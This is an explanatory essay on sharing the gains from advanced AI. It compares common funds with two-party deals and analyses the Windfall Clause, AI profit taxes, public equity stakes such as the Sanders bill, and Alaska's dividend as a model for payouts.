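# Sharing the gains from advanced AI: common funds and two-party arrangements

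## What there is to share, and the two basic designs

AI benefit sharing is the effort to spread the gains from advanced AI beyond the people who would receive them through the market. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and the earnings from those systems go first to their owners. If AI becomes transformative, changing the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, those earnings could be enormous, and most of the world would have no claim on them.

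Many people already call for sharing, for different reasons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes companies promising it in their mission statements, United Nations advisers asking for it on behalf of poorer countries, and officials close to the Trump administration favouring wider access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence abroad. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI. They agree much less about who would pay, through what body, and what would make the payers continue once they were rich.

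Every proposal has two roles. A developer is a company or state that builds the most advanced AI and would receive its gains first. A beneficiary is a person, group or state that is to receive a share.

### What counts as a gain

Profit comes to mind first, but a developer can have large revenue for years and little profit. Company value arrives sooner, because investors pay today for profits they expect later. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* has hundreds of billions of dollars of AI wealth soon becoming liquid, which means that the holders will be able to sell their shares for cash. These gains pass through few hands. Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, put revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects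 data on the industry.)

Other gains never appear in a developer's accounts. A clinic gains when it gets a competent translation for a fraction of a cent, as does a university that can use powerful chips it could not afford to buy. Whether such gains reach people on their own is a separate question from who owns the companies, and much of the disagreement about benefit sharing comes from treating them as one question.

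### Resources, access and proceeds

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by the stage of the business at which sharing happens. A developer or state can share the resources used to build AI, access to the finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

Development resources are computing power ("compute"), technical talent, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. They appeal most to governments that want to build their own systems, in their own languages, without depending on a foreign supplier. They are also the most expensive thing to share. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each resource is worth little without the others. Chips do not help a country whose engineers have left, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in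 India were still there in 2022. Dennis and colleagues raise a security concern, that the chips and know-how used to train a crop-disease model can also be used to train a dangerous one.

Access means letting people use a system that somebody else built, through an app, through an interface that other software can call, or by downloading the model itself. Recipients avoid the cost of development, but price can still shut them out. At the start of 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. Developers could charge less in poorer places, as streaming companies do, though customers elsewhere could then disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now favours "universal basic compute", which Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes as giving people access to AI's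 productive power in place of a fixed cash payment. The provider of a hosted service can usually switch it off, so a state that has rebuilt its hospitals around a foreign hosted model is open to threats.

Financial proceeds are the most flexible gain to share, because recipients can spend cash on AI or on something else they need, such as a roof. A company could pay people directly, or a public body could collect the money and pass it on. Both legal and political difficulties arise. Company directors owe duties to shareholders, who may object, and it is unclear whether outsiders should pay a country's citizens directly or go through a government that may keep the money.

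Proceeds can also be shared as income or as ownership. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that earns the income. (They take AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to include full robotics.) A basic income gives citizens very little control, because they can influence the payment only by voting for the politicians who set it. A state fund that owns shares gives the state a shareholder's vote and a claim on dividends wherever the company moves. Citizens have still more control if they hold shares in their own names. Two people may receive the same sum this year, one from a basic income and the other from a portfolio, but be in very different positions if the government changes its policy.

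### Common funds and two-party arrangements

Any of these things can be shared through a common fund or a two-party arrangement. A common fund is one body that collects contributions from many payers and pays many beneficiaries by a shared rule. Gavi, which pools donors' money to subsidise vaccines for lower-income countries, works roughly like this. In a two-party arrangement, one payer transfers money, technology or access to one recipient on terms the two agree on. The Export-Import Bank of the United States does this when it finances a poorer country's purchase of American AI, though Dennis and colleagues found that the bank had authorised only about $8 million of such financing between January 2020 and September 2023.

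Five questions separate the designs.

| | Common fund | Two-party arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Many payers, all into one body | One payer |
| Who holds the assets? | The fund, once the payers have handed them over | The payer, until each transfer |
| What rule sets the payout? | One rule for everyone, such as an equal sum per person | Whatever the two sides negotiate |
| Who can change the rule? | The fund's governing body, under its own voting procedure | The two sides jointly; in practice often the stronger one |
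| What happens on a breach? | All beneficiaries lose a little, and the other members can respond together | One beneficiary may lose everything, and may have to respond alone |

Two-party deals can require many more agreements than a common fund. If 5 developers each make a deal with each of 100 beneficiary states, there are 5 × 100 = 500 deals to negotiate and monitor. If each party instead makes one agreement with a common fund, there are 5 + 100 = 105. A sixth developer adds 100 deals in the first case and one agreement in the second. This comparison somewhat overstates the fund's advantage, because real developers would skip many of the 500 deals, while all 105 parties to the fund have to accept the same rule, which may take longer to agree on than any single deal.

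The two designs also spread the loss from a breach differently. Suppose each of the 5 developers gives 100 units a year. A fund with an equal rule pays each of the 100 states 5 units, and if one developer stops paying, every state drops to 4. If each developer instead has separate deals with 20 different states and pays each of them 5, then when one developer stops, 20 states lose everything and the other 80 lose nothing. Either way 100 units are missing, but the fund leaves 100 states with a small shared grievance, while the separate deals leave 20 states with a large one that the others don't share. It isn't obvious in advance which would worry a developer more, because that depends on whether the other 80 states would act to help the 20.

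Many real proposals combine features of both designs. A government could tax AI profits at home and spend the money through its foreign aid budget, collecting it as a common fund would but paying it out through two-party deals. Several states could jointly own a pool of computers, much as European states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, and so share machines instead of money. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that often starts from a windfall, has one owner and many beneficiaries. According to Prospect, the first was a Texan fund in the mid-19th century that paid for schools from land sales. OpenAI has proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" for the United States, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) cites industry estimates that companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their equity. Such a fund would benefit people in countries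 like Kenya or Bolivia only if the American government also chose to share the gains with their governments.

International politics may push states towards separate deals regardless of which design is better. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, suggests that the 20th century's turn from two-party dealing between states to international organisations may now be fracturing. If he is right, a new global body will be harder to found than the existing ones were.

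### Promises made before the money exists

Most sharing proposals ask for a promise now and payment later. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that would help both sides fails because both know that one side will later gain by breaking it. For example, you might refuse to lend money to a friend who is about to move abroad for good, because nothing would make her repay it. Similarly, an AI developer may now want things that beneficiaries can give, such as political support, customers, or a rival state's restraint. If it succeeds completely, it may need none of them, so the success that would make the share valuable could also remove the developer's reason to pay it.

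Courts solve much of this inside a country. Between countries, as Dennis and colleagues point out, robust enforcement is often missing, and the record of voluntary promises is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A country that plans its budget around a promised transfer and then loses it may also end up more vulnerable than if it had been promised nothing.

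Without a court, the parties need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each keeps out of self-interest. Two neighbours who take turns driving to work have one, because whoever skips a turn walks the following week. Trammell and Ho interpret tax compliance among the rich this way, with each paying partly because the others' taxes support a legal system that would force him to. This is a collective punishment, in which many parties respond to a broken promise, including those not directly wronged. They note that robot-owners could in principle use the same mechanism to hold one another to an annual gift to everyone else, but that nobody proposes relying on it, since a shock or a renegotiation among the rich could end it. How fragile such arrangements are is disputed. Trammell and Ho also observe that nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour the market values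 little, above all the elderly, and that this need not stop.

Whether self-interest is enough depends on how much a party cares about the future. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a party values a gain next year relative to the same gain this year. Someone who finds $90 today exactly as good as $100 in a year has a discount factor of 0.9. A developer with a high discount factor will give up some money now to keep a useful relationship, but one that expects a competitor to put it out of business next year will not. Beneficiaries also discount the future, and a government in a debt crisis may prefer a small payment this year to a large share of profits that may never come.

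Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* gives the case against waiting until the gains exist to bargain over them. People who do not yet know who will win tend to agree on terms that benefit everyone, while deals they strike afterwards reflect bargaining power. The best time to sign is therefore early, when a signature is hardest to rely on. Because people who don't know the outcome can also agree to foolish terms, Forethought would attach guardrails to early deals, including caps on how much of the future anyone can stake.

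A sharing arrangement has to pass three tests. The parties must join, including developers who could stay out. They must keep their promises once one side is rich and strong. And the gains must reach the people meant to have them. On this third test, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, set a strict standard for what counts as a benefit. They include only goods and services that a person is actually in a position to enjoy, not opportunities that depend on something she lacks, so a free chatbot would not count for a village with no electricity.

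### Would markets spread the gains anyway?

The first challenge to benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues list is that it may be redundant, because AI may become so cheap that everyone gets it. The evidence for this has become much stronger since they wrote. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question; under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Estimates depend heavily on method, and earlier ones cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, but all of them show costs falling.

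Falling prices make a given level of AI performance more affordable for poorer users. Dennis and colleagues estimated that moderate monthly use of a leading model cost about $18, or roughly 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given performance level falls more slowly as it ages, by about 4.7-fold a year when it is two years old. Even at that slower rate, the $18 would fall to about 80 cents in two years, less than 1% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. People can also run powerful models without a developer's continuing permission. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

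This argument has weaknesses. Roodman and Bye warn that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is only a rough guide to what AI costs in the market. Some developers may be selling below cost to win users, and prices could stop falling if competition weakens. About two billion people still have no internet connection, and cheaper models won't help them until someone builds the network.

The weightier reply is that people can use AI without owning any of it. If an employer replaces a call-centre worker in Manila with a model, she can use the same model on her phone for almost nothing, and she may pay less for some of what she buys, but her wage now goes to whoever owns the software and the machines. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) analyses several long-term scenarios for the United States, including a higher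 capital share, in which more of national income goes to owners and less to workers. The concern is greater between countries. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on, warned in 2021 that AI may undo development strategies built on cheap labour. Falling prices do not fix this and may speed it up, because cheaper models undercut workers sooner.

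The redundancy argument therefore does not apply equally to the three forms of sharing. It is strong against subsidies for ordinary access, which may pay for something that is about to cost almost nothing. It is weak against a claim on proceeds, partly because the competition that lowers prices also reduces profits. If markets really do pass all the gains to users, there is little windfall to share, and a promise that binds only above a very high level of profit, as in the proposed Windfall Clause, would cost its signers almost nothing. The difficult case is an intermediate one in which wages fall and the gains to owners are large in total but spread across chipmakers, landlords and thousands of ordinary firms, none of them profitable enough to trigger the promise.

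## How money and shares get into a common fund

There are three main ways to fill a common fund. Developers can promise it a share of their future profits, a government can tax the developers, or someone can give the fund shares in the companies now. The methods differ most in what the fund holds if AI earns much less than investors hope.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the best-known pledge in *The Windfall Clause*. A company voluntarily signs a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The other party is a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the common good.

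O'Keefe and colleagues set a rough threshold for a windfall at annual pre-tax profits of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They prefer a share of world output to a dollar figure because AI may make the economy grow very fast, so a profit that seems huge now could be ordinary in 2060.

Their schedule of rates is an illustration, not a final proposal. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The table applies the schedule to a firm whose profit equals 2% of world output, or $2 trillion if world output is a round $100 trillion.

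| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | none | $0 |

The firm owes $209 billion, a little over 10% of its profit, and nearly all of that comes from the 20% bracket. The 1% bracket is meant to get companies used to paying and to let the distributor learn how to spend the money while the sums are small. A record of payments also makes it harder for a signatory to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding.

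The schedule raises much less when profits are spread across firms. If two unrelated firms earned $1 trillion each, each would owe $9 billion, and the fund would get $18 billion from the same $2 trillion of profit. The clause therefore insures against one particular future, in which a single company earns profits on a scale no company has reached.

It is unclear whether directors may sign a pledge to share windfall profits, since they have to act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues look mainly at the law of Delaware, the legal home of a large plurality of major American corporations. Courts there defer heavily to directors' judgment, and a vague benefit such as goodwill can justify a gift. The gift must also be reasonable, and courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A firm with a very large windfall would give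 far more than that under the pledge.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the directors' decision to sign the clause by its expected cost on the day they made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for 2005, but nobody could have known then what the options would be worth. To estimate the clause's cost, they imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise costs about $650 million in 2019, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

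This defence gets weaker as success gets closer. With the same yearly payment and method, but a 10% chance and a start date nine years away, the expected cost is about $189 billion. Directors could still argue that the goodwill was worth it, but they could no longer compare the pledge to an ordinary donation. O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign. No leading developer is known to have signed in the six years since.

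If the big AI laboratories had all signed, the fund would have received almost nothing so far. World output is now above $110 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $110 billion, or 0.1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic are far below that, and *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) refers to their "struggle for profitability". In 2020 the only company above the threshold was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, while Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. The largest technology companies have grown a lot since then and one or two may now be above it, but a company with a profit of $150 billion would owe only about $400 million.

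A signatory that did reach a windfall would have a strong reason to dodge the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues go through the obvious routes:

- **Moving profits to a subsidiary.** The clause would count the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earned them.
- **Paying the money out as dividends first.** Company law allows dividends only from what remains after liabilities, and a binding pledge is a liability.
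- **Selling the AI business to a company that has not signed.** The sale price is itself profit, so the clause applies to it.

A harder case is a company that spends its income on data centres, pay and low prices and so never reports much profit. The smooth schedule helps a little, because a signatory always keeps at least half of each extra dollar. Basing the payment on the company's market value would help more, since managers can't push the share price down without angering shareholders. But a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

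### Why investors might prefer companies that have not signed

If two laboratories look equally likely to succeed, but only one has promised to give away a tenth of its profits in the best case, new investment should go to the other. O'Keefe and colleagues take this objection to such promises seriously because it would mean that the developers most willing to share were the least likely to succeed.

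How much a profit-sharing clause lowers a company's share price depends on how much of the company's value comes from the chance of extreme profits. If half of a laboratory's value comes from the chance that its profits will one day reach 2% of world output, a clause that takes a tenth of those profits should lower its share price by about 5%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the effect would be close to zero for most companies. It is probably larger for AI laboratories in 2026, whose investors are paying more for the chance of extreme success than for present earnings.

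O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the signatory could pay in shares instead of cash. It might give the distributor contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only after a set event, in this case windfall profits. The signatory could then sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of the distributor's claim on the windfall.

This answer is not very convincing. Paying in shares changes little by itself, because a company can sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back, so its owners lose about the same amount either way. Ranking new investors first protects them, but by shrinking the fund's claim. If every share issued after signing were exempt, a start-up could sign on its first day and raise money for ten years, and by then the pledge would cover only a small fraction of the company.

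A better version would give the fund a special class of shares at signing. These shares would be last in line for payment and worth very little at first. Every later investor could see the fund's claim and pay less because of it, so the cost would fall on the owners who chose to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid perverse incentives.

The objection is much weaker if all the main rivals take on the same obligation. A tax can impose that obligation without their consent, at least within one country.

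### Taxing profits or use

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that democratic governments have more legitimacy than a private distributor and more power to make companies pay. They would let a well-designed global tax replace their clause, but they doubt that such a tax is politically possible. A national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it, and companies that had already earned enough to owe a windfall tax could lobby hard against it.

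Governments can tax AI companies' profits or tax the use of AI, for example through a levy on each sale. The two approaches differ most when companies lose money. A developer with $50 billion of sales and $55 billion of costs owes nothing under a profit tax but $1 billion under a 2% levy on sales. It must either add that $1 billion to its loss or pass it on to customers. A levy on use therefore brings money into a fund sooner, but some of that money comes from higher prices for the people the fund is meant to help. It also raises nothing from people who run free models on their own computers.

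Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how capable AI would have to be before a government could pay for a basic income out of AI profits. The target is 11% of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for every American adult. The model makes these assumptions:

- Machines do a fixed 42% of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. AI makes the machines more productive at their tasks, but it doesn't take over new tasks or create new jobs.
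- The two kinds of work are poor substitutes for each other, so human work stays valuable as machine work gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.66.
- The cost of running AI and complying with regulation uses up 60% of the income from it.
- The government captures 14.5% of what is left, roughly the effective rate of American federal corporate income tax.

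Write *b* for the target as a share of GDP, *c* for the cost share, *Θ* for the share that the government captures, and *m* for a number that depends on how many tasks machines do and how much capital the economy uses. The required productivity of AI, as a multiple of the starting level, is then

γ\* = ( *b* / (*Θ* × (1 − *c*) × *m*) )^0.66

Nayebi calculates a threshold of about 5.6, meaning AI would have to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they were at the start. If the government captured a third of the income instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Capturing all of it would lower the threshold only to about 1.6, because the exponent is below 1, so each further increase in capture helps less. Nayebi concludes that moderate public capture achieves most of the reduction and that full nationalisation adds little. A smaller transfer of 5% of GDP would need a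 threshold of about 3.3 at the present rate.

The 5.6 figure implies an impossible result, because raising 11% of GDP in revenue would require AI income of 190% of GDP. The model calculates revenue by taking AI's share of national income, subtracting the 60% of it that goes to costs, and multiplying the rest by the government's 14.5% share. Even if the owners of AI received all of national income, revenue would be 0.40 × 0.145, or 5.8% of GDP, about half the target. The formula allows AI's share of income to exceed 100% because it keeps the ratio of capital to output fixed as AI improves.

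On these assumptions, no level of AI capability would fund the basic income at the present American rate of capture. The government would have to capture at least 27.5% of AI income after costs (11% divided by 0.40), and even a third would be enough only if AI's owners received 83% of national income. A lower cost share would reduce this requirement. Nayebi offers the model as a stress test, not a forecast. The corrected arithmetic strengthens the central claim, because better AI can't make up for a low rate of capture.

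Nayebi also finds that competition makes the target harder to reach, because it cuts the excess profits that a government could tax. Most of that effect comes from the first few rivals to a monopolist.

The usual way to avoid a profit tax is to report the profit somewhere else. An AI company can put its intellectual property in a low-tax country and have its other offices pay to use it. Nayebi proposes taxes on payments as they leave the country, minimum rates that governments agree on together, and better reporting of who pays whom for computing. These measures matter most for countries that import AI, which have few local profits to tax. Ordinary corporate tax already applies to AI companies, so it is the only one of the three methods in use now. But it collects little from companies that report losses, and the money goes into a national budget rather than a common fund.

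### Giving the fund shares

A fund that owns shares doesn't have to wait for profits. The idea of a public stake in AI companies moved from policy papers into American politics in 2026, partly because the head of OpenAI promoted it.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper doesn't specify who would pay for the fund. According to The Decoder, policymakers and AI companies are to work that out together. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page introducing the paper (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The paper doesn't commit OpenAI to paying anything, and the company's follow-up in August consisted of grants to 14 independent projects (*New policy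 ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

The private talks were more specific. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had been pitching a government ownership stake to officials for some time before the talks became public in June. According to Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake*, his model combined the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, with Trump Accounts, a federal scheme of investment accounts for children. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that by early July the stake under discussion was 5% of OpenAI, with the aim that other laboratories would give a similar stake. That aim partly answers the investor objection, since a laboratory that gave a stake would not be at a disadvantage to others that did the same.

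A gift of a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company has been seeking, while a Windfall Clause signed on the same day would produce no money at that point. The existing owners would pay for the gift, because each would own a slightly smaller part of the company.

Since then the talks have produced no public agreement. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In a later interview with TIME, Donald Trump said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and pointed to the government's deal with the chipmaker Intel as a model. But the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel, so a similar deal with OpenAI would put public money at risk.

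Government stakes in companies could go into a common fund only if Congress created one. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* describes how the White House, on learning that a sovereign wealth fund needed legislation, began buying stakes one deal at a time. Government departments hold those shares, and no rule requires them to pass the returns on to citizens.

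### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders would make the transfer compulsory. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would pay no cash and keep all its assets, but an investor who owned 10% of it would then own 5%. The shares would go into a national fund, and a seven-member commission would vote them.

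The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which the bill defines broadly to include large data centres, the chips and networking equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and models whose training took at least 10^25 operations. That breadth explains how Bernie Sanders's Senate office can estimate the fund at $7 trillion, which implies AI businesses worth about $14 trillion, ten times the valuation OpenAI wants. Companies that mix AI with other business, as Google does, would have 90 days to separate the two, and the Treasury would take half of the AI part.

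Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* includes measures to stop companies from avoiding what they owe. Buying back shares would not reduce the amount due. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States, with an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new home country. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%. According to the act's published summary, businesses that buy more than $25 million of AI products would have to report it, which would help the tax authority find sellers that did not come forward.

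The "one-time" tax has a continuing part that matters more to a growing laboratory. Whenever a company issues further shares, it must give the Treasury an equal number. If a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the Treasury, raises $10 billion from new investors, it is then worth $210 billion. The Treasury owns $105 billion of that, the new investors $10 billion and the old owners $95 billion, which is $5 billion less than before. Each dollar of new share capital costs the old owners 50 cents, and paying staff in shares has the same effect. AI laboratories do a great deal of both, so the bill would probably push them towards borrowing. The investor objection to a pledge applies much more strongly here, and the rivals that escape the requirement would be foreign.

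David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, called Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that putting the government in boardrooms would slow innovation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

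Sacks's warning applies less to the voluntary 5% stake, but both plans raise another worry, that the same government would decide whether to restrict a new model and would profit if the model sold well. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, makes a similar point about the stakes the government already holds. If the government owns part of one supplier and a competitor offers a better price, it isn't clear who gets the contract.

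BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action on the bill since it went to committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Republicans will soon lose control of Congress. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

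### Timing, risk and evasion

The methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same company. Suppose investors value it at $1 trillion today, though it makes no profit. In one future, AI disappoints, and the company is worth $200 billion and still makes no profit. In the other, it earns $2 trillion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion.

| What the fund has | Today | If AI disappoints | If AI succeeds |
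|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Nothing | Nothing | $209 billion a year |
| Profit tax at 14.5% | Nothing | Nothing | $290 billion a year |
| A donated 5% of shares | Shares worth $50 billion | Shares worth $10 billion | A claim on $100 billion a year |
| The Sanders levy of 50% | Shares worth $500 billion | Shares worth $100 billion | A claim on $1,000 billion a year |

The last column makes the shares look slightly better than they are. The fund's claim on profit turns into cash only when the company pays dividends or the fund sells its shares, and a growing company may pay no dividends for many years. Even so, the shares have some value in both futures. Transferring them early also protects against a broken promise, because the fund already holds them.

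If AI disappoints, who loses depends on what the public gave up to get its claim. Under a pledge or a tax, the fund receives nothing, but nobody has paid anything either. The danger is that people were counting on the money. A fund that holds shares loses value when their price falls. Futurism criticises OpenAI's plan for this reason, saying it ties people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The Intel stake has already risen from $8.9 billion to as much as $61 billion and then fallen to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

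A fund that owned half of every AI company would take half of every loss, and the payments that people had come to rely on would shrink. Sanders's office states that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI companies fell in value, which is true in the sense that the Treasury would have spent nothing on the shares. The fund would carry less risk if it sold some of its AI shares and bought other assets, and OpenAI's proposal does include investments outside AI. The Sanders bill leans toward keeping the shares, since its drafters specified that no payout should require the fund to sell them.

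A company can try to escape a pledge or a profit tax every year, because every year it has new profit to hide or move. With shares, the main chance comes before the transfer. The Sanders bill creates a strong incentive to evade at that point, since a company with $199 million of AI receipts owes nothing and one with $201 million owes a 50% stake. The Windfall Clause avoids such a jump by raising the payment gradually. After a transfer, owners can still move value out of the company, for instance by developing the next model in a new firm that they own themselves. A small donated stake can also shrink if the company issues new shares. If it paid its staff in new shares equal to a quarter of the existing total, the fund's 5% would become 4%, and the fund could do little about it unless the gift came with terms against this.

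## How a common fund pays out and who controls it

A fund that owns part of the AI industry must still distribute the gains. Its managers invest the assets, a spending rule limits how much can be withdrawn each year, an eligibility rule determines who the beneficiaries are, and someone sends out the money. Politicians can intervene at each step, and have done so repeatedly in Alaska, whose yearly oil dividend began in 1982, and much less in Norway.

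### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Senator Sanders's office expects his proposed fund to hold $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, it would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each American. Shared among everyone on Earth, the same amount would come to about $42 each.

Raising the payout rate does little to close that gap. Going from 5% to 6% would add about $200 to each American's payment, while opening the fund to the whole world would divide the payment by 24, because Americans make up only about 4.2% of the world's population (Bostrom, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). Even if the fund handed out all $7 trillion in one year, each person on Earth would get about $840. That is less than an American would get every year under the 5% rule, which would leave the fund in place.

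The fund can't raise its payout rate very far without shrinking in real terms. If its investments earn 3% a year above inflation and it pays out 5% of its value each year, its purchasing power halves in a little over 30 years.

A small payment can still matter to a poor person. The $42 is about 3% of yearly GDP per person in Ethiopia, while $1,020 is a little over 1% in the United States. The fund could pay only the poorest billion people, who would get $350 each. But someone would have to identify them, often in countries with poor records. An equal payment to everyone avoids that work but gives most of the money to people who need it less.

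### Alaska's dividend

In the 1970s, before Alaska had a fund for its oil money, legislators quickly spent nearly $900 million of it, according to Jones and Marinescu's *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund, whose principal the state can invest but not spend. The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

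The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula for the dividend:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five years and take 21% of the total.
2. Set aside half of that for dividends.
3. Divide by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $20 billion. Taking 21% gives $4.2 billion, and half of that is $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people. Income here excludes gains on assets the managers have not sold, so a rise in a share's price counts only when they sell it. The formula would therefore suit an AI fund badly, since most of its gains would be on unsold assets.

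Almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year qualifies for the state's dividend, including children and foreigners with permanent residence. People who spent the previous year in prison for a felony do not qualify. The legislature first planned to pay more to longer-term residents, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982, and Alaska has paid equal amounts since.

In 2016 Alaska faced a severe budget shortfall. The legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the formula, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each Alaskan got $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, citing a clause in the 1976 amendment that sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should go to residents automatically.

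The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids the state from reserving revenue for a special purpose, so that each year's legislature and governor keep control of spending. The court held that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. The legislature must therefore vote on the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

Lawmakers now set the amount themselves. The formula remains in state law, but they don't have to follow it, and since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years, according to Brooks's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) estimated that the formula would have paid about $2,350 in 2017, roughly twice the actual dividend. In 2026 it would have paid about $3,800, according to the Miami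 Herald, but Alaskans got $1,200, including $200 towards energy costs (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The state House voted down a budget with the $3,800 dividend, which depended on taking nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

The money that lawmakers withhold from the dividend mostly pays for public services. According to Brooks, the fund covers 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year. State law now caps the yearly draw, for dividends and services together, at 5% of the fund's average value over five recent years, or about $4.0 billion for the current fiscal year. Paying 600,000 people $3,800 each would take $2.3 billion of that. Still, cutting an equal dividend works like taxing every person the same amount, so a poor family of four loses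 as much as a rich one.

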